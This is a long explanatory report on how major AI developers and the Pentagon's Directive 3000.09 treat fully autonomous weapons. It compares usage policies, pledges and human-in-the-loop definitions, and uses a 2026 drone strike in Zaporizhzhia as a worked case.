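# The positions of major AI developers on fully autonomous weapons

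## What a fully autonomous weapon is and how AI developers are involved

A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human decision. Diplomats at the United Nations usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", and after more than a decade of talks they still disagree about how to define it. Navies have used narrow versions for decades to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a sailor to react. The debate has widened because image-recognition software now runs on computers cheap enough to put on expendable drones, and because general-purpose AI models can now read intelligence reports, draft a plan of attack or turn a spoken order into commands for machines.

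Those general-purpose models come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their best-known products are large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text, and often images, and can answer questions, write code and carry out multi-step tasks. The companies have taken positions on whether armed forces may use these models in weapons that choose their own targets. How much each position rules out depends on what "choosing a target" means, and a person or a machine might do that at several points in an attack.

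### One strike, step by step

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya attack drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like the gas station, and the drone then picks its final target by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, and that the drone failed to get around a building and blew up before reaching them. The account rests on Ukrainian officials and experts who examined wreckage. They found no antennas for an operator's signals, but they did find a small Nvidia computer whose unencrypted files showed what kinds of object to attack. The circumstantial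 case is strong, but it comes from one side of the war, and The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

An attack like this one has five steps: detection, identification, selection, approval and the attack itself. A sensor first detects an object. Identification establishes what the object is, such as a propane tank rather than a parked van, and selection picks that tank as the target. Approval is the decision to go ahead. If the investigators are right, the operators at Zaporizhzhia did all their work before detection. They chose the place and the type of object, and nobody looked at a particular tank and decided to destroy it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they "selected a target category, not a victim".

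The same strike could have run with more human involvement, which military writers describe in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it, and a person "out of the loop" has no part once the weapon is active.

| Step | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
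| Detection | Watches the camera feed or responds to an alert | Monitors the system | Has set the area and time before launch |
| Identification | Confirms what the object is | Can check the software's label | Has set the type of object before launch |
| Selection | Picks the target, or accepts the software's suggestion | Sees which target the software has picked | Does nothing |
| Approval | Must say yes | Can say no; otherwise the attack proceeds | Does nothing |
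| Attack | Orders the attack; software may steer the last stretch | Can abort while the link holds | Cannot intervene |

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that supervision on the loop, where a person can veto the machine's actions, turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, because machines act faster than people think and people tend to trust what a machine tells them. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) similarly argues that people who are formally in the loop, and so approve each strike, have little room to refuse because of institutional incentives and the opacity of the software. If these arguments are right, the first two columns differ less in practice than on paper.

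The vocabulary has a second weakness: whether a person is in the loop depends on which part of the process the loop covers. *Principles into Practice* illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile, which flies to an area of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests that it may be time to drop the loop phrases, since they falsely imply that somebody is watching throughout. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), ask instead for systems that require human input at specific steps of targeting. Such a rule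 is easier to check because one can ask which step it covers.

### Full autonomy, partial autonomy and decision support

The most widely used definition of a fully autonomous weapon comes from *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on the subject, usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, *can* select and engage targets without further input. A weapon with a supervisor who can override it still counts as autonomous, so the term covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" systems.

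Russia's V2U drone is likely an existing example of a fully autonomous weapon. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukrainian analysts found the drone had none of the communication parts an operator would need but had enough onboard computing power to run recognition software. In combat, the drones flew through jamming, picked targets independently and seemed to coordinate using visual markings.

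A partially autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon calls "semi-autonomous", automates some functions, such as tracking or final guidance, while a human chooses the target. Many Ukrainian drones with "last-mile targeting" are in this category. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot clicks on a target while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying toward it after jamming cuts the link. The software tracks the target roughly as a camera keeps a moving face in focus.

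Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human who decides whether to strike. Ukraine's Delta is an example. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Delta and similar platforms combine reports from drones, acoustic sensors and text-analysis tools into one live picture of the battlefield and help to correct fire. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), places autonomous weapons only in the execution phase of an attack, whereas decision support can shape several phases. A false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack, while one by a decision-support system goes first to a person, who may or may not catch it.

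The line between full and partial autonomy is not always clear. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator chooses a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leaves the weapon to attack its members. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group. By that test, the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous even though a human picked the gas station. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected the targets.

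Some missile defences already fire without a human approving each shot. The U.S. Navy describes the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, as able to search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, and to assess whether it has destroyed them. The peace research institute surveyed this and other systems in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) lists the survey's findings that weapons able to attack autonomously were mostly defensive, worked under human supervision, and were meant to fire by themselves only when a human had too little time to respond. The only offensive type the survey identified was the loitering weapon, which circles over an area and attacks a category of target, both set in advance by people. A company rule against every weapon able to select and engage targets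 would therefore also exclude a ship's last defence against missiles, unless the rule made an exception.

### The three rules of war at issue

Much of the unease about moving from missile defence to attack drones comes from three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, and to tell them apart from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

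These are rarely a problem for a Phalanx. Sari (2026), in a legal paper on target selection, notes that autonomous systems have so far mostly attacked things that are military by nature, such as missiles and warplanes, in places with few civilians, and expects AI to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. Civilians are more likely to be near a gas station in a city than on the open sea. Software that recognises propane tanks does not necessarily count the people beside them, let alone weigh their lives against the value of the fuel.

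Responsibility is also disputed. One view is that the commander who launches the weapon is responsible for what it does, as with any other weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, which is hard to show when a jammed drone kills someone whom nobody had in view. But this argument concerns punishing individuals. The duty to verify a target still applies, and a commander who launches a weapon that cannot meet that duty may already have breached it.

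### Where a language model could enter

Large language models have little to do with most of this hardware. The software on AI-guided drones is usually a small vision model trained to recognise a short list of objects in a camera image. A CSIS study covering the war to about the start of 2025 found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. Even so, automatic navigation over the last stretch raised the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. An expert in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says nobody gains from putting an expensive model on a machine that makes one flight.

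Language models are most likely to be used in intelligence analysis, not in the weapon itself. A Ukrainian tool called Griselda extracts information from group chats and intercepted Russian communications, and language models are good at sorting text on that scale. A model that has processed the reports can also list targets worth attacking, rank them and propose a plan for each. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and Tan finds it unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories. If a human approves every strike, no fully autonomous weapon is involved, even though the model has identified the targets and done much of the selection.

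A model could also direct several drones from a server. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in awards, for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into orders for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) calls this software an orchestrator. Scout AI, a Californian startup, has demonstrated one named Fury. It belongs to a family of models that, as Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains, take video and a written instruction as input and output actions for a robot. In Scout AI's account of the demonstration, the commander states an objective, Fury drafts a plan, the commander approves it, and Fury then assigns tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. Because the commander approves the plan before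 Fury assigns tasks, whether a human selected the target depends on how much the plan fixed and how far the model may depart from it.

The remaining possibility is to run the model on the weapon itself, which is known as edge deployment. Size and cost are obstacles for now, but the military has a reason to want it, since jamming and scarce bandwidth force each drone in a swarm to carry much of its own computing power (DroneDJ, 2026). Even if a company forbids edge deployment, its model could still choose a drone's target over a radio link.

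All such rules depend on the company controlling access. CSIS reports that Russian developers build military and government applications on models whose weights anyone can download, including Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. A developer cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computer. Nvidia has a similar problem with hardware. According to The Insider, the company confirmed that the modules in photographs of the Russian wreckage were its own, but denied selling them in Russia and said it could not track each device through resale.

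### Telling a ban from a condition

A categorical ban excludes a use regardless of the technology's reliability, the state of the law or the customer. A conditional limit stops applying when a stated condition changes. The two can sound alike. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the rule would lapse if the technology improved, if the law or policy changed, or if a human supervised.

A rule that a company's models may never select a person as a target is a categorical ban. If the company instead says that today's models are too unreliable for the task, the rule lasts only until models are reliable enough, and nobody knows when that will be. A promise to keep out of autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control holds only as long as that requirement does, and in July 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A rule against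 use "without human oversight" depends on the meaning of "oversight", which could mean that a person decides on every strike or that a supervisor has a stop button.

Whether a limit is categorical doesn't determine how much it covers. A company could permanently ban its models from drones but still let them rank targets, while a conditional limit might cover every step from detection to attack until the condition is met. A company can also rewrite either kind of rule, so a rule that is categorical as written may not last.

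One document is seldom enough to establish a company's position. A usage policy sets terms for customers in general, but a contract can give one customer different terms. Company leaders explain in interviews how they interpret a rule, and in court a company has to defend its interpretation against an opponent. Tests and reports from war provide evidence of whether the models and the people using them behave as the rules assume.

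The orchestrator contest shows how much developers' conduct can reveal beyond their written positions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Anthropic entered while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The bid is compatible with those limits if people were to select the targets, but a reader of the limits alone would hardly have expected it. OpenAI backed another company's entry and limited its part to turning voice and other instructions into digital commands, whereas xAI, according to The Decoder, worked on the whole project. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. This followed an internal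 ethics review, which reporters learned of from records.

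## Pledges, principles and usage rules the companies have published

Researchers and company founders made public promises about autonomous weapons years before anyone sold access to a large language model. Those promises were brief, and the firmest was a flat refusal. The rules AI companies publish today are longer, and several leave room for a government to negotiate different terms.

### The open letters and the 2018 pledge

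On 28 July 2015, at an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires, several thousand researchers called in an open letter for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Many states now favour "meaningful human control" as a standard, under which people must be able to understand, limit and stop an attack. One example in the letter was armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria. The letter excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets, and the word "offensive" excluded missile defences such as the Phalanx.

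The argument was largely about cost. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so the signatories expected that once a major power built them, every army would follow, and terrorists and dictators soon after. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, eventually counted more than 20,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. The signatories asked governments to act but made no promises about their own work.

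The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), came from the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies, including Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. It was addressed to the parties to the convention (CCW), who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The founders welcomed a new group of government experts, regretted that its first meeting had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues, and urged governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not contain the word "ban". Fortune (2017) noted that the accompanying press release mentioned a ban, so people who cite the letter as the industry's call for prohibition are relying on the press release's wording.

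In July 2018, signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* agreed that "the decision to take a human life" should never be left to a machine. They pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg, signed, as did Musk and Jeff Dean, then head of AI research at Google. Google DeepMind also signed as an organisation. According to the institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had joined by the day of the announcement.

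The pledge is a categorical ban that better technology would not end, since the objection is to delegating the decision to kill at all. The signatories presented it as a standard for themselves while international law was lacking, so a treaty might one day replace it. Conn defines the weapons as ones that identify, target and kill a person when nobody makes the final decision to authorise lethal force, so human supervision matters only if it amounts to approval. A supervisor who can only stop an attack would not seem to meet that test. The definition excludes systems that only defend against other weapons, and it is hard to apply to a case like Zaporizhzhia, where the drone was apparently looking for objects rather than people.

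The pledge bound few of today's developers. Its list of organisations does not include OpenAI or DeepMind's parent, Google, and Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. Suleyman later went to Microsoft, and Musk founded xAI, which worked on the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest described above. That work needn't breach the pledge if people select the targets, but the pledge has no procedure for checking this and no penalty for a breach.

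### Google's principles of 2018 and 2025

Google wrote its first rule on weapons because of a protest by its own staff. In 2017 the Pentagon had started Project Maven, which used image recognition to pick out objects in the drone video that analysts could not keep up with, and Google supplied some of the software. When the contract became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. On 1 June Google's cloud division told staff that it would not renew the contract. Maven was a decision-support system at the time, with people reviewing what the software flagged, so the employees were objecting to something well short of a fully autonomous weapon. (It has since become a targeting system used in war.)

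Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping to injure them. As written, the ban was categorical and covered weapons whether or not a human fired them. The word "principal" weakened it, because software that recognises vehicles in video, for example, has many purposes, and people can disagree about which is the main one. Pichai also said that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

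On 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting the ban, Google replaced the principles and removed the whole list of excluded applications, including the clause on surveillance that violates international norms. In the new version, Google commits to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but sets no rule about weapons. In a post announcing the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, justified it by arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that supports national security.

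That argument, even if persuasive, has little to do with the old rule's rationale, since the 2018 clause was not conditional on the state of international competition. Hassabis had also signed the 2018 pledge, and Google DeepMind, which he runs, is still listed as a signatory. The laboratory therefore remains formally committed to not supporting lethal autonomous weapons, although its parent company's published principles no longer include such a promise.

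### OpenAI's rules since January 2024

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, dropping a ban on "military and warfare" uses but still telling users not to develop or use weapons. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the revision as an effort to be clearer and give more service-specific guidance, and does not mention armed forces. Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes* reports that the company wanted to be able to discuss cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure, but wrongly says that the ban on weapons development was also removed. OpenAI repeated in a later statement on national security that its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

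The revision therefore let the armed forces use the model for tasks such as writing a maintenance schedule, but on paper it still ruled out use for weapons. The present policy, in force since 20 November 2026, keeps that distinction. It forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included, in the same words as OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). It also requires OpenAI's approval for any national security purpose, and forbids automating high-stakes actions in national security without human review.

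These rules apply to customers in general, but OpenAI may grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to otherwise prohibited uses, and gives national security as an example. An approved customer must still follow a separate set of principles, which the company released on 8 July 2026 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). These principles are the published rules for an armed force that has obtained an exception, and they also cover OpenAI's existing work with the Pentagon.

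OpenAI's principles are much more permissive than the usage policies. OpenAI will not support systems that find, choose and attack targets by themselves "without appropriate levels of human authorization" and without human-set limits on operation. Under the principles, appropriate judgment requires informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target, duration, geographical area and constraints on use, but not a human decision on every action of the system. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", though software that automates much of it gets closer scrutiny.

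The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone had set the type of target and the place, and its battery limited the duration. A similar weapon could meet that list of conditions alone, even though it would be fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Other parts of the document weigh against approving it. OpenAI requires that AI be reliable enough for the purpose and that human judgment be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It also promises to ask whether a system allows real judgment "during the act of decision-making", which a drone with no radio link does not. The principles don't settle which passage prevails, so a reviewer at OpenAI could use them to approve or refuse such a weapon.

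It is also unclear how this fits with OpenAI's simpler public promise. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement at the end of February 2026, it named an unqualified red line, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", which a statement from OpenAI (2026) repeated in June. OpenAI describes the red line as consistent with the July principles. It may be, if it is a stricter promise about one contract, or if "autonomous weapons" there means only weapons without appropriate human authorisation. The second reading would allow much more than the red line's wording suggests.

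The limit could lapse if models improved, because OpenAI bases its list of unsupported uses on its "current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks, and safeguards" and expects to adjust how it carries out its commitments as these change. It compares the process to common law, in which decisions on particular cases build up precedent. Unlike courts, which publish their precedents, OpenAI has committed only to sharing its own internally.

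### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has the most detailed weapons clause. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids customers to design, produce, modify or test weapons, or to develop or operate software for them, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also forbids putting weapons on drones, vehicles or "any unmanned or autonomous platforms". A separate section on surveillance forbids tracking people without their consent for "battlefield management". These clauses cover much more than fully autonomous weapons, and would also exclude fire-control software on a gun that a soldier aims and fires.

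An excerpt kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, shows the older clause as it stood in the spring of 2026. It covered designing and developing weapons and ways of delivering them, and evading controls on their purchase, but the excerpt does not mention targeting or fire control. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says the company drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. There is some support for calling the change to the weapons clause a clarification, because an earlier help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, already described the policy as prohibiting "the design or use of weapons".

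Anthropic has new rules for customers who use its model, Claude, to control machines in the physical world. If Claude steers a civilian drone where people may be present, and no human approves its commands, a qualified person must be able to watch the drone and stop it at any time. The drone must also stop or go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Ukrainian drones with last-mile targeting, by contrast, continue toward their targets after losing contact with their operators. Following Anthropic's rules would not make an armed drone acceptable, since the ban on weapons applies separately.

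As written, the ban is categorical and would still apply with better models, a change in the law or a human supervisor. But Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers, suited to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate. In the December 2025 version of its help page, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and said the prohibition on weapons still applied. It also listed factors it would consider, including the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking to the company and the strength of democratic oversight.

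Within three months, Anthropic was describing a much narrower limit. On 27 February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, it said it supported every lawful national security use except fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. It justified the first exception by saying that today's models are not reliable enough, an objection that better models could remove. Anthropic categorically bans the public from using Claude to help aim a gun, but the limit it offered the armed forces was conditional and covered only weapons that operate without a human decision.

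### The other developers

The table compares these rules with those of the other companies. The last three columns give the answers, based on each rule's wording, to the three questions that distinguish a ban from a condition. Companies often revise these pages, so the entries for Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are current as of the dates shown.

| Developer | Document and date | What it rules out | Exception for governments | Lapses if technology improves? | Lapses if law or policy changes? | Lapses if a human supervises? |
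|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy, November 2026 | Developing or operating weapons software, including for targeting | Yes, by contract, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, all customers | Usage policies, November 2026 | "Weapons development, procurement, or use" | Yes, case by case | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, national security customers | National security principles, July 2026 | Use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability" | Written for governments | Possibly | Not stated | Yes, if the judgment is "appropriate" |
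| Google | AI Principles, February 2025; generative AI policy, December 2024 | Nothing specific to weapons | Not needed | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| xAI | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Critically harming human life; developing weapons of mass destruction | None in the clause | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Code of conduct for AI services, 2025 | Decisions that may injure someone, if made without appropriate human oversight | None in the clause | No | No | Yes |
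| Amazon | AWS Responsible AI Policy, 2025 | A lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control" | None in the clause | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 acceptable use policy, April 2025 | Military and warfare uses; weapons development | Yes, for the US and some allies | No | No | No |
| Mistral | Apache 2.0 licence of Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Nothing | Not needed | No rule | No rule | No rule |
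| DeepSeek | Licence of V3, December 2024 | Military use "in any way" | None | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | MIT licence of R1, January 2025 | Nothing | Not needed | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Alibaba | Apache 2.0 licence of Qwen3, April 2025 | Nothing | Not needed | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Moonshot | Modified MIT licence of Kimi K2, July 2025 | Nothing | Not needed | No rule | No rule | No rule |

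Amazon's clause is the only one in the table that directly addresses lethal autonomy in rules for all customers. It is also easy to satisfy. A weapon that attacks by itself while a supervisor watches is arguably under human control, and because the clause requires authorisation *or* control, a commander's decision to launch might be enough. The clause does not cover a model that only draws up the list of targets, because that model performs no lethal function. Microsoft's rule has a similar structure but does not mention weapons, and what it requires depends almost entirely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

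xAI's wording is hard to apply to war. A ban on critically harming human life would, read literally, exclude every lethal weapon. But the policy is addressed to ordinary users, and the weapons it names are biological, chemical and others of mass destruction. Had xAI meant to keep its models out of armed drones, one would expect a clause on conventional weapons, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Google's policy for generative AI contains rules against promoting violence and against automated decisions that damage people's rights without human supervision, with examples from fields such as employment and healthcare. It would be a stretch to read either as a limit on a military customer.

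Meta's policy prohibits all military use of its Llama models, including administrative uses such as a chatbot for supply clerks. In November 2024, however, Meta opened the models to US agencies working on defence and to their contractors, and it later extended the offer to allied countries. Whether military use is allowed therefore depends on who the customer is.

Mistral and the Chinese developers in the table mostly use standard open-source licences. Apache 2.0 and MIT let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, usually on condition that they keep the copyright notice. This is partly a matter of principle in the open-source movement, whose accepted definition of an open-source licence does not allow restrictions on fields of use. A developer that forbids weapons use therefore cannot call its licence open source under that definition. DeepSeek released its V3 model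 under a licence that prohibited all military use, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such clause. Similarly, OpenAI bans weapons uses in its usage policies, but in August 2025 it released its gpt-oss models for download under Apache 2.0, which contains no such ban.

### What a published rule can establish

A usage policy is good evidence of what a company is willing to forbid publicly, and it gives employees, journalists and customers a text to hold the company to. Google staff had no such text when they objected in 2018, but later objectors could cite one until 2025. However, a company can revise its policy without anyone's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave about a month's notice of their autumn 2026 revisions.

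Both companies openly reserve the right to replace their public rules with the terms of a government contract, which are usually secret. Their strictest published clauses therefore apply mainly to people who were unlikely to use a chatbot to build weapons. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, it itself criticised other laboratories for relying primarily on usage policies as safeguards in national security work, and claimed that its own approach gave better protection. The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had offered no proof that the contract would hold to its stated limits.

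The effect of a usage rule also depends on how the model behaves. A model trained to refuse requests about weapons can stop a breach that no employee of the company sees, but a customer may ask for that training to be relaxed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from records obtained through a lawsuit, that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A company can meet such a request without changing its usage policy, but a model that seldom refuses makes the policy easier to break.

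To enforce its rules, a company has to see what customers do. When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can look for misuse, and Anthropic describes a team that does this and can warn, slow down or cut off offenders. This is harder on a classified military network. OpenAI accepts that its view into highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited". It proposes that government officials oversee use there, with audit logs or automated monitoring where the risk justifies it, which would leave the customer doing much of the checking on itself.

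Nobody checks whether people who download a model's weights follow the company's usage rules. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied, correctly, that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but the policy gave it no control over the copy the researchers already had.

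## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and its demand for any lawful use

The Pentagon argues that AI companies don't need their own limits on autonomous weapons because the law and its own policy already deal with the danger. The department first issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and OpenAI cites it in its Pentagon contract. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike, though people often think it does.

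### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not specify when people must exercise their judgment. A commander might judge every target, or might make only one decision, to release a drone that will search an area for a certain type of vehicle.

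Other provisions narrow this a little. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended; if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive also adopts the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody could switch off a drone that has no radio link, like the one at Zaporizhzhia, though an automatic cut-off might satisfy this principle. But the directive treats weapons with a human supervisor as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so it clearly allows for ones without.

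An article in Lawfare explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't prohibit any specific type of system and only determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. Critics regard the lack of a prohibition as the directive's main fault. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, argues that the directive could make it easier to develop such weapons.

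The directive is more demanding about testing. Developers must check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, for example by jamming it or setting out decoys. They must look for unanticipated behaviour and test again after later changes. For a weapon built around a commercial language model, this would presumably mean new tests whenever the company supplied a new version. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It leaves minimum reliability thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering, and requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

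### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of senior officials.

| Type of weapon | Senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, and targets only materiel | Not required |
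| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and targets only materiel | Not required |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic attacks | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people as targets | Required before development and again before fielding |
| Approved autonomous weapon with substantially different software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures | Both reviews required again |
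| Cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons | Directive does not apply |

A weapon that needs review must be approved twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give both approvals, together with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The officials verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon's method of selecting and attacking targets accounts for risks to non-targets, and that a legal review has taken place. Before fielding, they also require proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

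The exemptions from review cover only autonomous weapons that target "materiel", which roughly means military equipment. A ship's Phalanx gun can qualify, but a fully autonomous weapon that seeks out individual soldiers would need the review. Materiel may still have people inside, such as the pilot of an attacking aircraft.

The semi-autonomous category is a much larger exemption. It includes weapons that find, track and identify potential targets, rank selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Gubrud (2015) objected that the 2012 version allowed weapons in this category even if their purpose was to kill people. The 2023 revision kept the exemption and still defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select its own targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A developer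 can't avoid review by adding a manual mode to an autonomous weapon. But a drone that could choose its own targets might still avoid review if its developers intend it to attack only targets an operator has picked.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in it. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, but the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

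Outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through senior review since 2012. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell the group whether any weapon had. Either the department had developed no weapon that needed review, or it had kept the reviews secret.

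### The overdue update and the dispute over definitions

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a new review every year. There is no public sign that the Pentagon had issued an update by early December, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

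The memorandum gives few clues about what the new version will require of the people using these weapons. It calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a supervisor with a stop button could satisfy the definition.

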